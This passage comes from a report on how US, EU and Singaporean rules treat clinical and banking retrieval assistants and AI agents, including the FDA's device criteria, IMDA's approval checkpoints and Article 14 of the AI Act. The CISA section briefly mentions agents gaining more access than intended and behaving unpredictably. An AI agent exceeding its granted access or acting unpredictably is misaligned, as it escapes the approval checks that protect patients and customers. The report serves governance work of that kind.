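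The retrieval assistant in the hospital example, which reads a guideline and answers a doctor, comes close to qualifying. It may fail the third criterion because "Restart after two days" is a single instruction rather than a set of options. But the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

The fourth criterion requires more than a citation. The FDA recommends that software identify its sources, for example with a guideline's date or version, show how the patient's details match them, and point out missing data. It also recommends a plain-language description of how the developer built and tested the software. One of its examples of regulated software ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies. This software fails the criterion because the clinician can't open the full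 study reports or see which studies best match her patient. By the same reasoning, the hospital's assistant should link to the full guideline and show that it assumed a normal risk of bleeding because it had no surgeon's notes.

In the March town hall transcribed in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that software built on a language model may meet the fourth criterion if clinicians can sufficiently review the basis of its recommendations.

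However, the criterion concerns what a clinician is able to review, and Ding and colleagues found that people often leave citations unopened. The FDA partly accounts for automation bias by treating software for urgent decisions as failing the criterion, because people rely more on automated suggestions when they are short of time. The law firm Covington objects in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency has not defined "time critical". At the town hall, the official said that software predicting a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours fails, but that a 24-hour window is not always decisive. A doctor treating a patient who is bleeding heavily has no time to read a paragraph, unlike one who plans to restart a patient on a tablet in two days.

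The exemption also covers only advice to professionals. If the hospital offered the same retrieval assistant to patients, its recommendations would make it a device, even though it still only searched and answered. (The FDA chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk software of this kind.)

### What the test implies for an agent

The FDA looks at each function of a product separately, so one agent can contain both exempt and regulated functions. The guidance does not discuss agents that place orders, but its criteria suggest the following for the hospital:

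| Function | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the doctor from a dated guideline | Exempt, or a device for which the FDA does not enforce the rules | She can check the basis before acting |
| Drafts an order for her to revise and sign | The same, if the draft shows its basis | The FDA treats some treatment plans that a professional reviews and finalizes this way |
| Places the order itself | Device | It replaces her judgment, and she has nothing to review beforehand |
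| Tells the patient a restart date that no doctor has approved | Device | The recommendation goes to a patient |
| Analyzes a stream of readings from a bedside monitor | Device | The readings form a pattern, so it fails the first criterion |

The last row shows that a system can become a medical device because of the data it reads, even if it gains no power to act. A single laboratory result counts as medical information, but glucose readings every 30 minutes count as a pattern. A hospital that connects its retrieval assistant to a new data source may therefore change the assistant's legal status.

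A company can sell a medical device if it meets the requirements for devices, which can include getting the FDA's clearance or approval first. In December 2025 the FDA cleared a narrow, clinician-supervised language-model function from UpDoc, according to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics. Innolitics describes a mixed design in which the model handles the conversation and ordinary software follows a fixed protocol for the treatment.

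The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires an outside body to assess software with a medical purpose if the software provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The requirements become stricter as the possible harm from a wrong decision grows. Unlike the US rules, the regulation has no exemption for software that lets a doctor check the basis for its recommendations, so a retrieval assistant that is exempt in the US could still be a regulated device in Europe.

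### The FDA's proposal to rank software by what it does

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper that would give more weight to action. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that it rates each function on two scales, one for the activity the software performs and one for the consequences of relying on a wrong output. The first scale has four levels, which fit the hospital's systems roughly as follows:

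| Level of activity | In the hospital |
|---|---|
| Information that does not direct an action | "The guideline distinguishes normal and high bleeding risk" |
| Information that directs an action | "Restart on Thursday" |
| Action under a clinician's supervision | The agent prepares an order and waits for a signature |
| Autonomous action | The agent places the order |

Risk depends on the second scale as well as the first. In the FDA's examples, as Innolitics reports them, software that autonomously prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection carries less risk than software that autonomously starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Advice on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain ranks high even though it is only information, and adding "talk to your doctor" does not make it less directive. Software for patients may also rank higher because patients can't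 check the output.

This is a better guide to risk than the word "agent", because a wrong sentence can do more harm than some actions. It also fits what is known about testing, since the FDA would evaluate the finished product instead of the underlying model. For agents, it would test whether they recognize tool errors and stop for a person before irreversible actions. One method it suggests is running the system on real cases while hiding the output from the people giving care, much like the first stage of a gradual release.

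Covington notes that the paper does not settle which functions count as devices, how much evidence each level would require, or how the scales relate to the existing device classes. The paper also does not propose separate rules for agents. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA asks whether multi-step action, the use of outside tools and fewer opportunities for human review call for additional evaluation or oversight.

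The FDA states in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the web page that accompanies the paper, that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not change policy. Comments closed on October 19. The trade journalist Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency aims to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year. Until then, the hospital has to work with the four criteria.

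### Banking: both designs fall outside the guidance

Bank regulators use "model" to mean a quantitative method that turns data into estimates, such as credit scores. In April 2026 three US agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, issued new guidance on how banks should manage the risks of such models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". A retrieval assistant is generative, and an agent built on a language model is both generative and agentic, so the guidance excludes both systems without distinguishing between them.

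The new text replaces guidance that US banks had used since 2011. The OCC also withdrew a booklet for its examiners, a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and a 2021 statement on models that help detect money laundering. For conventional models, the new guidance covers development, testing, validation, monitoring and vendor products. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and banks will not face supervisory criticism for ignoring it.

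A bank's agent might read a loan application, request a credit score from a conventional model and send the applicant a decision. The guidance would seem to cover the score but not the agent's reading of the application or its message to the applicant. An agent that misreads the applicant's income could therefore feed a wrong number into a validated model.

If a US lender turns down an application for credit, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles the applicant to specific reasons, whether a loan officer relied on a retrieval assistant or an agent made the decision. Giving those reasons is harder with an agent, because the bank has to know which steps and data led to the refusal, and without a full record of the run it may not. Banks must also report suspicious transactions, even though the regulators withdrew their statement about the models used to find them.

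The exclusion is based on how new the technology is and does not imply that the risk is low. The agencies announced in April that they would issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. Such a request collects comments but does not create duties.

A bank can set stricter limits for itself. IMDA describes how Bank of Singapore, a subsidiary of OCBC, uses agents to draft memos about where a customer's wealth came from. The agents extract figures from tax and property documents, write the draft and check it. They start only when a fixed workflow triggers them, and they can't make decisions about credit or accepting a customer. People check the figures partway through and approve the final memo. The bank calls the system agentic, but its output is text for a person, so it shares many of its risks with a retrieval assistant.

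### Government and critical infrastructure: limiting what an agent can reach

On May 1, 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published guidance on AI agents. *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* recommends that organizations begin with low-risk tasks. In its announcement, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2026), said that agents are becoming part of mission-critical environments, where their autonomy and connections to other systems create new risks. These include agents gaining more access than intended, unpredicted behavior, and gaps in accountability.

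The agencies recommend strong identity management, several layers of defense, continuous monitoring, regular security assessments and threat modeling, which means systematically working out how an attacker could misuse the system. Most of these are familiar security practices, and the agencies advise organizations to incorporate the risks of agents into their existing security frameworks.

CISA describes keeping agents away from sensitive data and critical systems as "limiting agent autonomy". Strictly speaking, this limits an agent's permissions rather than its autonomy, so an organization that follows the advice on access still has to decide which actions need a person's approval.

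### Singapore: limits in advance and approval at checkpoints

Singapore's framework for agentic AI deals with both. The government launched it in January 2026 as guidance for organizations, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a statement from the digital ministry, MDDI. IMDA published version 1.5 in May and updated it in June, after feedback from more than 60 companies.

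The first step is to decide whether the task needs an agent, since a fixed workflow may work better. If the task does need one, IMDA advises organizations to limit the agent's tools, data and freedom to plan before they deploy it. Limits in software are preferable to instructions in a prompt. An agent should also have its own identity, tied to an accountable person or department, and no more access than the person it works for.

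The second step is to require approval at significant checkpoints. IMDA lists high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behavior as checkpoints, and suggests that users may add their own. The hospital's draft order would need approval because it is high-stakes, and its message to the patient would need approval because IMDA counts sending communications as irreversible. If the approver can't be reached, the system should refuse the action by default, so the message would be delayed if the doctor were asleep.

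Dayos, a software company in one of the framework's case studies, shows how to base checkpoints on the risk of each action. It scored every type of request to its IT help desk by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, status questions | Resolve the request with the user, without an engineer |
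| 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, releases of live software | Nothing; people do the work |

Out of 1,000 requests, engineers would review 300 of the agent's proposals, compared with 900 if they had to approve everything it handled. This should reduce approval fatigue, but the plan relies on the actions taken without approval being as reversible as Dayos believes. For example, a password reset for the wrong person can let an intruder in before anyone corrects it. Dayos has a reviewer check a sample of these actions every two weeks, which could find such a mistake but probably not in time to prevent the intrusion.

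IMDA also recommends checking whether human approval works by tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to decide. Very few rejections may be a sign that approval isn't working, and planting errors to see whether people catch them could confirm this.

### The EU AI Act: oversight as a legal duty

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, context and level of autonomy.

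Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness and deciding who receives public benefits, and the Act also treats many medical devices as high-risk. A retrieval assistant can therefore be high-risk, while an agent that books meeting rooms usually is not. A system with a listed use is exempt if it does not materially influence a decision, for instance because it only does preparatory work. This exemption does not apply to systems that profile people. A bank's assistant that finds the relevant page of a lending policy might be exempt, but an agent that decides on the loan would not be.

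Article 14 is fairly easy to apply to a retrieval assistant, because a person can disregard the assistant's output by not acting on it. With an agent, it may be too late to reverse an output, as with the message to the patient. Oversight measures must match the system's autonomy, so a provider would have good reason to require approval before an agent sends such a message, although the article does not list specific actions that need approval.

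As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties from August 2, 2026, for the listed uses and a year later for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, respectively. An organization that buys an agent now may well still be using it on the later dates, so it makes sense to require a stop control and approval steps in the contract.

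### Should agents have rules of their own?

The case for separate rules is strongest where existing ones assume that a person receives advice before anything happens. The FDA's fourth criterion can be used to judge a recommendation, but it is little help in judging an agent that takes 50 steps and changes a record along the way. Access rules have a similar problem. IMDA notes that current authorization systems usually have fixed scopes and expect one identifiable user, whereas an agent's needs change during a task and it may act for several people or start other agents. A general duty to control access does not specify how to do so in these cases. Regulators can also exclude the new systems before they have anything to replace the old guidance, as happened in banking.

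Supporters of existing duties can reply that "agent" is a poor legal category. Because vendors use the word loosely, a rule for agents could burden products that only answer questions and fail to cover a fixed program that messages every patient. A company could also avoid the rule by calling its agent a workflow. Duties such as giving a rejected borrower the real reasons for the decision avoid this problem because they apply however the bank made it.

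The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports ranking devices by how independently they act and how much harm an error could do, but warns that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools. It also calls for excluding software that is not legally a device. The Chamber represents companies that make these products, so it has a stake in the rules, but the warning about delay deserves an answer. If a retrieval assistant had to pass every test meant for an agent, a hospital might keep using an outdated paper guideline instead.

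Binding rules would probably be better based on what a system can do and whether someone can check its actions first. A program that places drug orders without a signature should face the same duty whether it runs a loop or a fixed sequence. Guidance for agents can then cover the methods that only they need, such as testing whole trajectories. Many existing duties take effect only after someone has suffered harm, which is a serious gap. For actions that nobody can undo, such as sending a message that tells a patient to take a drug, regulators have a good case for requiring approval or an equally reliable check beforehand.
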